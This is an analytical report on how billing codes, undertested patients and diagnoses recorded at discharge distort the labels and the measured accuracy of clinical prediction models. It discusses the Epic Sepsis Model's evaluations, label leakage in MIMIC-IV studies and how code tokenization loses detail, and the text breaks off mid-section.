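In the example with 10% prevalence, *q*₁ is 0.585 and *q*₀ is 0.083. A model that ranks every patient with the condition above every patient without it would have an AUROC of only 0.75 against the codes. Except by chance, a model can score higher only if the coding errors are predictable and it has learned to predict them. A high AUROC against codes can therefore partly measure how well the model predicts coding.

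### Two groups with the same disease

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same pattern of illness, with 100 cases in each group. Coders record 40% of the cases in group A and 20% in group B, with no false codes. A model learns the chance of a code perfectly in both groups.

| Patients in each group | True risk | Predicted risk in A | Predicted risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at high risk | 40% | 16% | 8% |
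| 200 at medium risk | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 700 at low risk | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated to the codes. For example, the model predicts that 8% of the high-risk patients in group B will get the code, and 8% do. But it ranks medium-risk patients in group A above high-risk patients in group B.

If a hospital can give extra monitoring to 200 patients, the model will select the 100 high-risk patients in group A and 100 medium-risk patients from the same group, who together include 65 cases. Ranking by true risk would select the 100 high-risk patients in each group, who include 80 cases. Yet a developer who compared the two rankings on coded data, as is usual, would choose the model's, because its 200 patients include 26 with the code and the better selection includes only 24.

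The misranking occurs because the model's inputs distinguish the groups. If they didn't, the model would predict the average for each level of risk, 12% for high-risk patients and 7.5% for medium-risk ones, and rank them correctly. Leaving out the group's name is rarely enough to prevent the misranking, because the number of earlier diagnosis codes, the ward and the typical set of tests can all reveal where a patient was treated.

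### Patients nobody tested

Using laboratory results as the label avoids differences in coding, but it still misses cases when nobody orders the test. The Toronto hospital ran fewer of each relevant test per day than Stanford did, so its laboratory results may also have missed more cases.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when developers label untested patients as healthy. The labels are then sure to be correct only for patients who had the test, assuming the test is accurate. The paper defines disparate censorship as testing two groups at different rates, and undertesting as testing one group less than another at the same level of risk. Undertesting can occur even when the groups' overall testing rates are equal. The paper cites lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biases in the cardiac evaluation of women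 as examples of unequal testing, and it identifies further instances in a research database of hospital records.

Undertesting and poor coding can produce the same labels. Suppose coders record half of confirmed cases in both groups, but clinicians test 80% of patients with the condition in group A and 40% in group B. The codes will then capture 40% and 20% of cases, as in the table above. Training the coders would not close that gap, because it comes from the difference in testing.

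Unequal testing does not always harm a model. If clinicians skip only patients who don't have the condition, every label is still correct. Chang and colleagues proved that undertesting causes no gap in ranking accuracy between two groups if their inputs are identical and relate to the disease in the same way. If the inputs differ, then under simplifying assumptions undertesting the lower-risk group still causes no gap, but undertesting the higher-risk group can. Equal accuracy does not rule out harm, because a model can miss the same share of patients in both groups. If clinicians act on a score that is too low, they may not test the patient, who then enters the data as another healthy case.

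### Sepsis in claims and in charts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. No single test confirms it, so every study has to choose a definition, and billing codes for sepsis often disagree with clinical criteria. *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* (Donnelly, Dai and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of finding sepsis in Medicare claims with three sets of clinical criteria. It covered 2,217 suspected infections among older Americans whose medical charts could be linked to their claims. Depending on the method and criteria, the claims identified 27% to 57% of the infections that met the clinical criteria for sepsis (sensitivity) and correctly excluded 82% to 94% of those that did not (specificity).

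Sensitivity was lowest when the sepsis codes in a Medicare quality measure were compared with criteria based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which assigns points for the failure of organs such as the lungs, kidneys and liver. The codes identified 249 cases and the SOFA criteria identified 541, but only about 146 cases were identified by both. The two methods still agreed on 77% of the infections because most infections were not sepsis by either method.

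The codes were also more likely to pick out the sickest patients. In the 90 days after admission, patients with the Medicare sepsis codes died at about twice the rate of those who met the SOFA criteria (296 versus 141 deaths per 100 person-years). Because the codes miss milder cases more often, a model trained on them probably learns to find severe sepsis that clinicians recognized. Many of the milder cases count as negatives, including some patients whom an early warning could help.

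Clinical criteria are also an imperfect standard. About a third of the infections that met the SOFA criteria met neither of the other two clinical definitions. The claims date from 2003 to 2012, and hospitals have since changed how they code sepsis, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model combines vital signs, laboratory values and other data from the record into a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

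According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed its sepsis model by counting the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and setting the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Andrew Wong, who led the university's evaluation, said that this trained the model to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis", according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Both the billing code and the onset time depended on clinicians recognizing the sepsis, so a case they missed altogether was unlikely to have either.

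Wong's team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. This reference standard therefore used codes too, but a code alone was not enough. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

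The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709), although it issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. Of the 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Jercich quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. At a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Raising the threshold could not have improved the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

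Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers reported the same number, counting septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. They considered it low because it was 7% of all sepsis cases, and the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find each of these patients. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how quickly staff can check an alert and how much patients would benefit from earlier treatment, neither of which the study measured.

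Karandeep Singh, another of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its onset but was not wrong. He considered the billing-code definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both accuracy figures can be correct, because Epic measured how well the model predicted sepsis as Epic defined it.

### Predictions made before treatment

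The Michigan validation differed from Epic's own test in two ways. It used a different definition of sepsis, and it excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), shows how much excluding those scores can matter. It kept the model and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which predictions were counted.

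The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and tested the model over three periods, using each patient's highest score in each period. The AUROC was 0.87 when the test included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when it included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third test also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since these orders suggest that the clinician already suspected sepsis. The AUROC then fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, and the model flagged only 20% of the sepsis cases. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

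The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment. But predictions made earlier in a stay are also harder because less information is available. To separate these explanations, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first order. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the decline would probably have happened with any model, but the larger drop for Epic's model fits the researchers' explanation that it relied on what clinicians had already done.

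### The successor model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) quotes the company as saying that the new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, which "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, but older clinical criteria were available when Epic developed the first model.

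Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their SOFA score rises by at least two points. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from the record, by looking for antibiotics ordered close in time to a culture of blood or another body fluid. A diagnosis code is no longer necessary, but the label still depends on clinicians' actions. If nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, the patient counts as not having sepsis.

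Andrew Wong also led the largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems and defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria. Across the health systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which was still running in the background on the same patients. With each health system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1.

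Version 2 also did much better before clinicians had acted. Its AUROC was only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, when calculated only from scores before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the cases it caught, version 2 typically alerted between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order.

These results leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using a score from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. Alerts from version 2 could have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a Sepsis-3 case, which would have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small.

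In a second study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained version 2 on local records at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters. They repeated the test with three definitions of sepsis, none of which was a billing code alone.

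| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Medicare's SEP-1, in a form a computer can apply | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| CDC's Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Version 2 learned from Sepsis-3 cases, so a test against Sepsis-3 alone would favor it, just as a test against billing codes favored version 1. The high AUROCs under the other two definitions suggest that the model learned more than the details of its own label. Still, the number of cases among the same patients varied by a factor of about 2.5 across definitions, so a hospital's estimate of how many cases the model catches depends heavily on the definition it chooses.

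With Sepsis-3 as the definition, version 2's AUROC did not fall when the researchers left out scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores from after the first lactate test, although another measure of accuracy improved. Version 2 therefore appears to warn of some cases before clinicians begin to treat them, which version 1 did not do at Michigan.

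False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, version 2 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases at Mass General Brigham but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. The high overall AUROC of 0.89 is also partly due to the mix of patients. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to recognize as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Comparing 0.89 with the 0.63 from Michigan in 2021, which covered only hospitalized patients, would therefore exaggerate the improvement. The comparison by Wong and colleagues is fairer because both versions scored the same patients.

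Neither study measured whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. That study identified sepsis patients from billing codes, so staff who were paying more attention to sepsis might have diagnosed and coded more mild cases. If 20 of 100 coded patients die before the alerts, and staff then code 40 more patients with mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the number of deaths stays the same.

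Many hospitals have been slow to switch. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

### How much of the failure came from the label

Version 2 performed better than version 1, but the differences in their results can't be attributed solely to the switch from billing codes to Sepsis-3, because Epic changed several other things at the same time. Version 1 was a regression model with fixed coefficients, while version 2 combines many decision trees and can be trained on each health system's local records. Wong and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for version 1's poor performance: the use of antibiotics as an input, the nonclinical label, and poor generalization to new hospitals.

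The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Measured accuracy also depends on how predictions are scored. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They first used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked at every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. The second method is closer to what clinicians experience,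 and at the suggested threshold it implied about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

Together, these studies show how far the AUROC can move when the training label stays the same.

| What varied | What stayed the same | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores counted: whole stay, before sepsis criteria, before treatment | Version 1, hospital, sepsis definition | 0.87, 0.62, 0.47 | Kamran and colleagues |
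| Health system | Version 1, sepsis definition | 0.65 to 0.84 | Wong and colleagues |
| Scoring method: per stay, per hour | Version 2, hospitals, sepsis definition | 0.86, 0.62 | Tuttle and colleagues |
| Sepsis definition used in the test | Version 2, patients | 0.85, 0.89, 0.94 | Dutta and colleagues |

Several of these differences are as large as the gap between Epic's reported accuracy and the Michigan result. Dutta and colleagues also mention an evaluation in which version 1 had an AUROC of 0.83 when ICD-10 codes defined sepsis. We would expect this if the model had learned to predict billing, but the hospital was also different, and version 1 did about as well under Sepsis-3 at the highest-scoring of Wong's four health systems.

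The billing label probably contributed to the weaker performance of the first version of Epic's model. Claims miss a large share of clinical sepsis, and training on them does not reward a model for ranking the missing cases highly. To measure the effect, researchers would need to train two models on the same patients with the same inputs and method, one to predict sepsis codes and the other clinical sepsis, and compare both with physicians' chart reviews. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment for cost, changing only the label. None of these evaluations of Epic's model did so, so they cannot show how much of version 2's improvement came from abandoning billing codes.

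## When a code enters the record

The tests of Epic's sepsis model showed that measured accuracy can depend on which parts of a hospital stay the test includes. Diagnosis codes create a similar timing problem. Hospital coders usually assign them after the patient has left, so even a correct code can arrive too late for a model to use.

### A stay described from its end

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, describe a hypothetical patient who comes to hospital with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, and the patient develops septic shock and, several days later, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first evening, a doctor could have entered only "abdominal pain". The coder, who reads the chart after the death, records appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. They may omit the pain because it is a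 routine symptom of appendicitis.

Research databases often attach these final codes to the admission as a whole, without times. Suppose a developer combines them with patients' first vital signs to train a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die. The training data will then contain a patient who has just arrived with abdominal pain and already has a code for cardiac arrest. The model trains on information that would not exist when a hospital needs the prediction, a problem called label leakage.

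### Predicting death from codes alone

To find out how much the final codes reveal, Ramadan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and about 2% of the admissions ended in death. They trained three common types of model to predict those deaths using only diagnosis codes from the same admission, deliberately leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs.

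The models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more inputs. The most influential codes explain these high scores. In the simplest model, a logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by about 113, and a code for a palliative care encounter by about 98. The brain death code records the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate codes, which ranked first in the other two models, often mean that doctors and families already expected the patient to die.

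In one model that predicted death, a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye, ranked 17th in importance, although it has no obvious connection with death. The researchers suggest that clinicians record such a minor problem when a patient is stable enough for them to attend to it, so the code may signal a low risk. A patient in septic shock could have the same injury without anyone recording it. This explanation is a guess, because the ranking measures how much the model relied on the code and does not show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

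Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, selecting them in order of citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, even though the codes are assigned after discharge, as documented for both databases. The review did not measure how much each study's accuracy depended on the codes. The code for diabetes would have improved a model's accuracy much less than the code for cardiac arrest. The researchers suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they could not test this.

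### Why correct codes still mislead a model

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die in hospital. Coders correctly record a cardiac arrest for 12 of those 20 and for 5 of the 980 who survive. A model whose only input is this code learns that patients with the code have a 71% risk of death (12 of 17) and patients without it have a 0.8% risk (8 of 983). Its AUROC on the finished records is 0.80.

When the hospital runs the model on 1,000 new patients at admission, none of them has had a cardiac arrest in hospital yet. The model gives every patient the same risk, 0.8%, which is too low on average and does not rank them, so the AUROC is 0.5. Every code in the training data was correct, but the model learned to predict a low risk when the cardiac arrest code was missing, and at admission that code is always missing.

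Adding useful early information may not help. Suppose low blood pressure on arrival makes a cardiac arrest more likely but doesn't help predict death once it is known whether the arrest happened. A model trained on both blood pressure and the code for cardiac arrest will give blood pressure no weight, because the code already contains everything that blood pressure could add. The model's predictions at admission therefore don't use blood pressure, even though it is the only informative input at that point.

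*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of backdating diagnoses in data from 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients. The researchers trained logistic regressions to predict death by the day after discharge, and changed only the rule for which events the model could use. One rule allowed only information available at the time of the prediction. The other backdated every diagnosis from the stay to the moment of admission, as a careless data conversion might.

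| Training data | Test data | AUROC 6 hours after admission | AUROC 48 hours after admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available information | Available information | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 | 0.963 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Available information | 0.642 | 0.694 |

A developer who backdated the codes would have reported an AUROC of 0.965 at six hours, but the model would have scored only 0.642 with the information a hospital has by then. A model trained on properly timed data would have scored 0.829, so backdating inflated the test result and produced a worse model.

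Testing on new patients does not expose this kind of leak if their records contain it too. Ramadan and colleagues tested their models on later admissions of patients who were not in the training data, and the AUROCs were still above 0.97. Testing at other hospitals has the same weakness. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) used separate hospitals for training and testing, and predicted death in intensive care from diagnoses recorded during the same stay. Cardiac arrest and acute respiratory failure were among the most influential codes, and the paper describes them as clinically intuitive. The study can still compare ways of representing codes, which was its aim, but its accuracy figures do not show how well a model would warn of a death in advance.

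### Which codes a model can use

Whether a code is safe to use depends on when it became available, and different parts of the record follow different schedules.

| Information | When it becomes available | Use in a prediction during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from earlier stays | Before admission, if coding is complete | Generally safe |
| Problem list, the clinicians' running list of diagnoses | When a clinician adds an entry | Safe if the entry time is known and comes before the prediction |
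| Final diagnosis codes from the current stay | Usually after discharge | Unsafe |
| Procedure codes from the current stay | During the stay or after discharge | Safe only if the time of entry is known |

Ramadan and colleagues consider it safe to assume that clinicians know about chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Even the codes for these conditions need checking, because a hospital may revise them during a payment dispute with an insurer. Codes that pass the check can still be wrong, and some conditions may have no code at all.

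American hospital records also contain a present-on-admission flag, which marks conditions that the patient already had on arrival. Coders assign the flag after the code, using the whole chart, so it doesn't show whether a condition had been diagnosed by admission. In the abdominal pain example, appendicitis could have the flag even though nobody had diagnosed it at admission.

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that staff may enter the procedure code for inserting a catheter right away, or only when they review the bill after discharge. Either way, the time attached to the code may be when the procedure took place. A developer who treats that time as the time of entry will give the model some codes that were not yet in the record.

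### Building a test that respects time

A sound test starts by fixing the moment of prediction, τ. Yang and colleagues then include an event only if

event time ≤ τ and availability time ≤ τ

For one patient in the data, staff took blood for thyroid and vitamin B12 tests about 40 hours after admission, and the results entered the record at about 48 hours. A prediction made at 44 hours must leave out those results, even though the blood was already in the laboratory.

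Albu and colleagues recommend dating an input from when it enters the record, but an outcome such as kidney injury from when staff took the sample that revealed it, since that is when the patient had the condition. If a diagnosis code has no time, they suggest placing it at the end of the admission. This may exclude some diagnoses that doctors knew about earlier, but it prevents the final codes from leaking into predictions made during the stay.

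They also describe a way to check the software that prepares the data. The developer runs it once on the full record of a completed stay, then again on the same record released step by step, stopping at each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same inputs for each prediction. If the inputs for Tuesday morning change when Friday's data are added, the software is using information that wasn't available on Tuesday morning.

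The choice of patients can leak information too. A developer who wants to predict complications in heart patients might select them by their discharge codes, which nobody has on the first day. Yang and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of this problem because it included only stays of at least 72 hours, and a hospital can't know at six hours who will stay that long. The restriction applied to all their models, so the comparison between them holds, but a hospital might not get an accuracy of 0.829 across all new admissions.

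Another mistake is to follow patients for different lengths of time. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis dataset that records patients who develop sepsis until it begins and everyone else until discharge. A model can then identify the patients without sepsis from events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

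Even with diagnosis codes removed, a model can still use information that was not available at the time of prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes, which have no timestamps, from a model that predicts, 48 hours into intensive care, whether a patient will die. A second check found that an earlier version of the model had used the total length of the intensive care stay, which is known only when the stay ends. The paper replaced all of the earlier results.

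Small timing errors usually matter much less than backdated codes. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on event times, ignoring the delay before results became available, its AUROC stayed within 0.012 of the properly trained model's. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of how well models can list a patient's diagnoses when an emergency department decides whether to admit them, found a somewhat larger effect. Using the times when results became readable excluded 19.3% of radiology reports and 2.7% of laboratory results. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses it finds, fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

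Many datasets do not allow the stricter test. Yang and colleagues had to assume that information was available as soon as the event occurred for 11.3% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in a dataset from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado.

Clinical notes raise a further difficulty because they may mention a discharge or treatment that staff are still planning. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that filtering notes by time does not remove such clues. Whether they count as leakage depends on the model's purpose. The note was available at the time of prediction, but a model that repeats the doctor's plan adds little to it.

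*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses a more direct check for AI systems that explain their decisions in words. It labels each piece of evidence with a random four-character code. If a system with the complete record cites the code of a result that was not yet available at the time of the decision, it has relied on hindsight.

### Models limited to what was known during the stay

*Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (Khezrimotlagh, 2026) used the order of the codes as a substitute for timing, because its billing data contained no times. Its models used data from 50,000 emergency department visits in New York State to predict whether patients would return within 30 days. Models given only the first five diagnosis codes, the first five procedure codes and a summary score for chronic illness had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56. The best model given all the codes reached 0.57.

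The small difference does not show that early codes are sufficient, because none of the models predicted return visits well. The order of codes is also a poor guide to when clinicians reached each diagnosis. The main diagnosis is normally listed first on a claim, but clinicians may have reached it only at the end of the visit. The summary score also used all of a visit's diagnosis codes, including those beyond the first five.

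In *Subcategorizing EHR diagnosis codes to improve clinical application of machine learning models*, Reimer, Dai and colleagues (2021) found that the codes in hospitals' own records for a single stay came from eight sources, including the admission record, the problem list and billing. They sorted the codes into groups such as admitting diagnoses, medical history and discharge diagnoses, but could not place 31% of them, most of which came from billing. A model that used the sorted codes to predict death after a transfer between hospitals had an AUROC of 0.81 in testing, compared with 0.46 for a model that used unsorted codes.

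That comparison probably overstates the benefit of sorting. The unsorted model had scored 0.95 in training, so it had mostly learned quirks of its training data. The two models also had different numbers of inputs. The better model still used discharge diagnoses, including cardiac arrest and do-not-resuscitate status. Sorting would let a developer remove these and measure the remaining accuracy, which the study did not report.

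Newer models that simulate a patient's future are trained on events in the order they occurred. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues tested Epic's Comet models, which learned from the records of 118 million patients. To predict what would happen during a visit, Comet received the patient's earlier history and the visit's type, department and any main complaint, but none of the visit's diagnoses.

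*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for intensive care at Mass General Brigham. It placed each stay's diagnosis codes at the time of discharge and gave the model only problem-list diagnoses from before admission as history. The model could therefore learn to predict the final codes without using them to predict earlier events. Its predictions 24 hours into intensive care had a mean AUROC of 0.836 across 19 outcomes, about the same as the best of 144 conventional model configurations on the same patients (0.834). The 0.836 is not directly comparable with the 0.97 from final codes because the MIMIC-IV studies predicted different outcomes, but a hospital would have the inputs used in *TWICE* when it needed the prediction.

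## What the code lists can and cannot represent

A code that reaches the record in time can still leave out much of what the clinician knew. Some of that information never entered the record, and developers discard more when they convert the record into a form a model can read.

### From a chart to a sequence of tokens

Many recent models of patient records borrow their design from language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the medical version, a token stands for a recorded event or part of one, and the vocabulary is the full list of tokens the model can read. Epic's Comet models have a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens, including 2,429 for diagnoses, according to Waxler and colleagues.

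Comet splits an ICD-10-CM code into as many as three tokens: the first three characters, the next two and the last two. The code S72.001A, for a broken neck of the right femur, becomes S72, 00 and 1A. The woman with pneumonia at the start of this report had the codes J18.9, which becomes J18 and 9, and E87.1, which becomes E87 and 1.

Her hospital stay would begin with tokens for the type of visit, the department and her main complaint, followed by the four diagnosis tokens. Her sodium test takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the result, because Comet sorts the results of each test into ten equally common ranges. Each antibiotic order takes three tokens and the chest X-ray takes one. Other tokens mark the passage of time, and a last one marks the end of the stay. Epic's database dates diagnoses only to the day, so Comet puts those from the same day in random order. The sequence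 doesn't show that pneumonia was the main reason for the admission.

### What the sequence leaves out

A woman who goes home after four days in hospital with pneumonia and a man who spends a month there with the same diagnosis are both represented by the tokens J18 and 9. Other codes on his record may show how ill he was, but the pneumonia code doesn't. Some codes do include severity. Chronic kidney disease, for example, has a separate code for each stage.

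Tokenization can also remove information about severity that the record contains. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blood potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 milliequivalents per liter. Both are too high, but the second is much more dangerous to the heart. A model that sorts results into ten ranges will probably put both in the top range.

Diagnosis codes also don't show how sure the doctor was. Hospital and outpatient coders follow different rules for "probable" diagnoses, so the same suspected pneumonia can appear as J18 (pneumonia) in hospital records and as a cough in outpatient records.

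Most of the several thousand known rare diseases have no ICD-10 code of their own. They share codes with other disorders, so a model trained only on codes cannot learn how any one of these diseases progresses.

ICD-10-CM has codes for social circumstances such as homelessness, low income and problems related to living alone, but clinicians seldom use them. CMS found such codes in the 2019 claims of only 1.59% of people in traditional Medicare. About 9% of Americans aged 65 and over were below the official poverty line that year, so the absence of a code provides almost no information about a patient's circumstances.

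The table separates what never reached the record from what Comet's designers left out, again using the woman with pneumonia.

| Information | In the hospital's record | In Comet's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium that caused the pneumonia | No, because nobody identified it | No |
| Her temperature and breathing rate | Yes | No, Comet omits vital signs |
| The physician's doubts | Perhaps, in the notes | No, Comet omits notes |
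| Her blood sodium of 128 | Yes | Only as one of ten ranges |
| Whether she lives alone | Only if someone asked and wrote it down | Only if a clinician coded it as a diagnosis |

A developer can recover the vital signs by rebuilding the dataset and training again. No amount of retraining will recover the bacterium.

Patient selection also discards information. Waxler and colleagues kept only adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which removes people who get most of their care elsewhere or little care anywhere. Treatment at a hospital that doesn't contribute to Epic's database leaves a gap in a patient's history that can look like a period of good health.

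### Raw codes, truncated codes and clinical groups

A simpler and older method gives a model one yes-or-no input for each code, which produces a great many inputs. The Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV, for example, contains more than 15,000 different ICD-10 codes (Hama, 2025, *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*). Many are rare, so developers often merge codes before training.

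The easiest way to group diagnosis codes is to truncate each one to its first three characters. This takes no medical knowledge, but it can merge opposite conditions. Low sodium (E87.1), high sodium (E87.0), low potassium (E87.6) and high potassium (E87.5) all become E87.

Clinical groupings rely on expert judgment. The single-level version of the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sorts ICD-9-CM diagnoses into fewer than 300 categories. In an example from the software package *dxpr*, a patient's three codes, 785.50, 785.52 and 785.59, all fall under "shock". Code 785.52 is septic shock, which needs different treatment from shock caused by bleeding.

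The Elixhauser list is narrower, covering about 30 conditions, most of them chronic, that tend to worsen a patient's outlook whatever the reason for admission. Payment categories can also serve as groups. *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models* describes how Medicare's model of deaths after a heart attack combines four of the condition categories used in risk adjustment into a single diabetes variable. The model therefore counts diabetes the same with or without complications.

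*Impact of Diagnosis Code Grouping Method on Clinical Prediction Model Performance* (Kansal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways to represent diagnoses, using data from several sites: raw ICD-9-CM codes, truncated codes, single-level CCS and Elixhauser. CCS performed about as well as raw codes, and Kansal and colleagues recommend it as a baseline because its categories also make clinical sense. Elixhauser could not map the vast majority of raw codes, so a model that uses it alone leaves out most recorded diagnoses.

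It may seem odd that a model can lose so much detail without becoming less accurate. The reason is that detail about rare conditions is hard to estimate. Suppose patients with a rare code have a 30% risk of death, and the group that contains the code has a 20% risk. The group is large, so a model can estimate its risk almost exactly. If the model uses only the group, its prediction for these patients is 10 percentage points too low. If it uses the code, its prediction is right on average, but with *n* training patients its typical error is

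√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

With 10 patients that is 14.5 points, so the group gives the better prediction. With 100 patients it is 4.6 points, and the code gives the better one. The two methods predict equally well at 21 patients.

A larger dataset should therefore favor finer groups, and research on insurance payments is consistent with this. *Development and Assessment of a New Framework for Disease Surveillance, Prediction* used claims from privately insured Americans to compare how well three groupings predicted spending. An updated version of CCS had 26% more predictive power than the condition categories that the US government uses to adjust payments to some private insurers. A new, more detailed system had 46% more, without meaningful overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). The gains mattered most for patients with rare conditions.

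This doesn't contradict Kansal and colleagues, who used older codes and predicted clinical outcomes. But it shows why equal average accuracy is weak evidence that a grouping is harmless. Predictions can get much worse for a few hundred patients with a rare disease while barely changing the average across a million patients.

### Models that predict the next recorded event

Comet and similar models learn by predicting what comes next. At each point in a patient's history, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training then minimizes the average of

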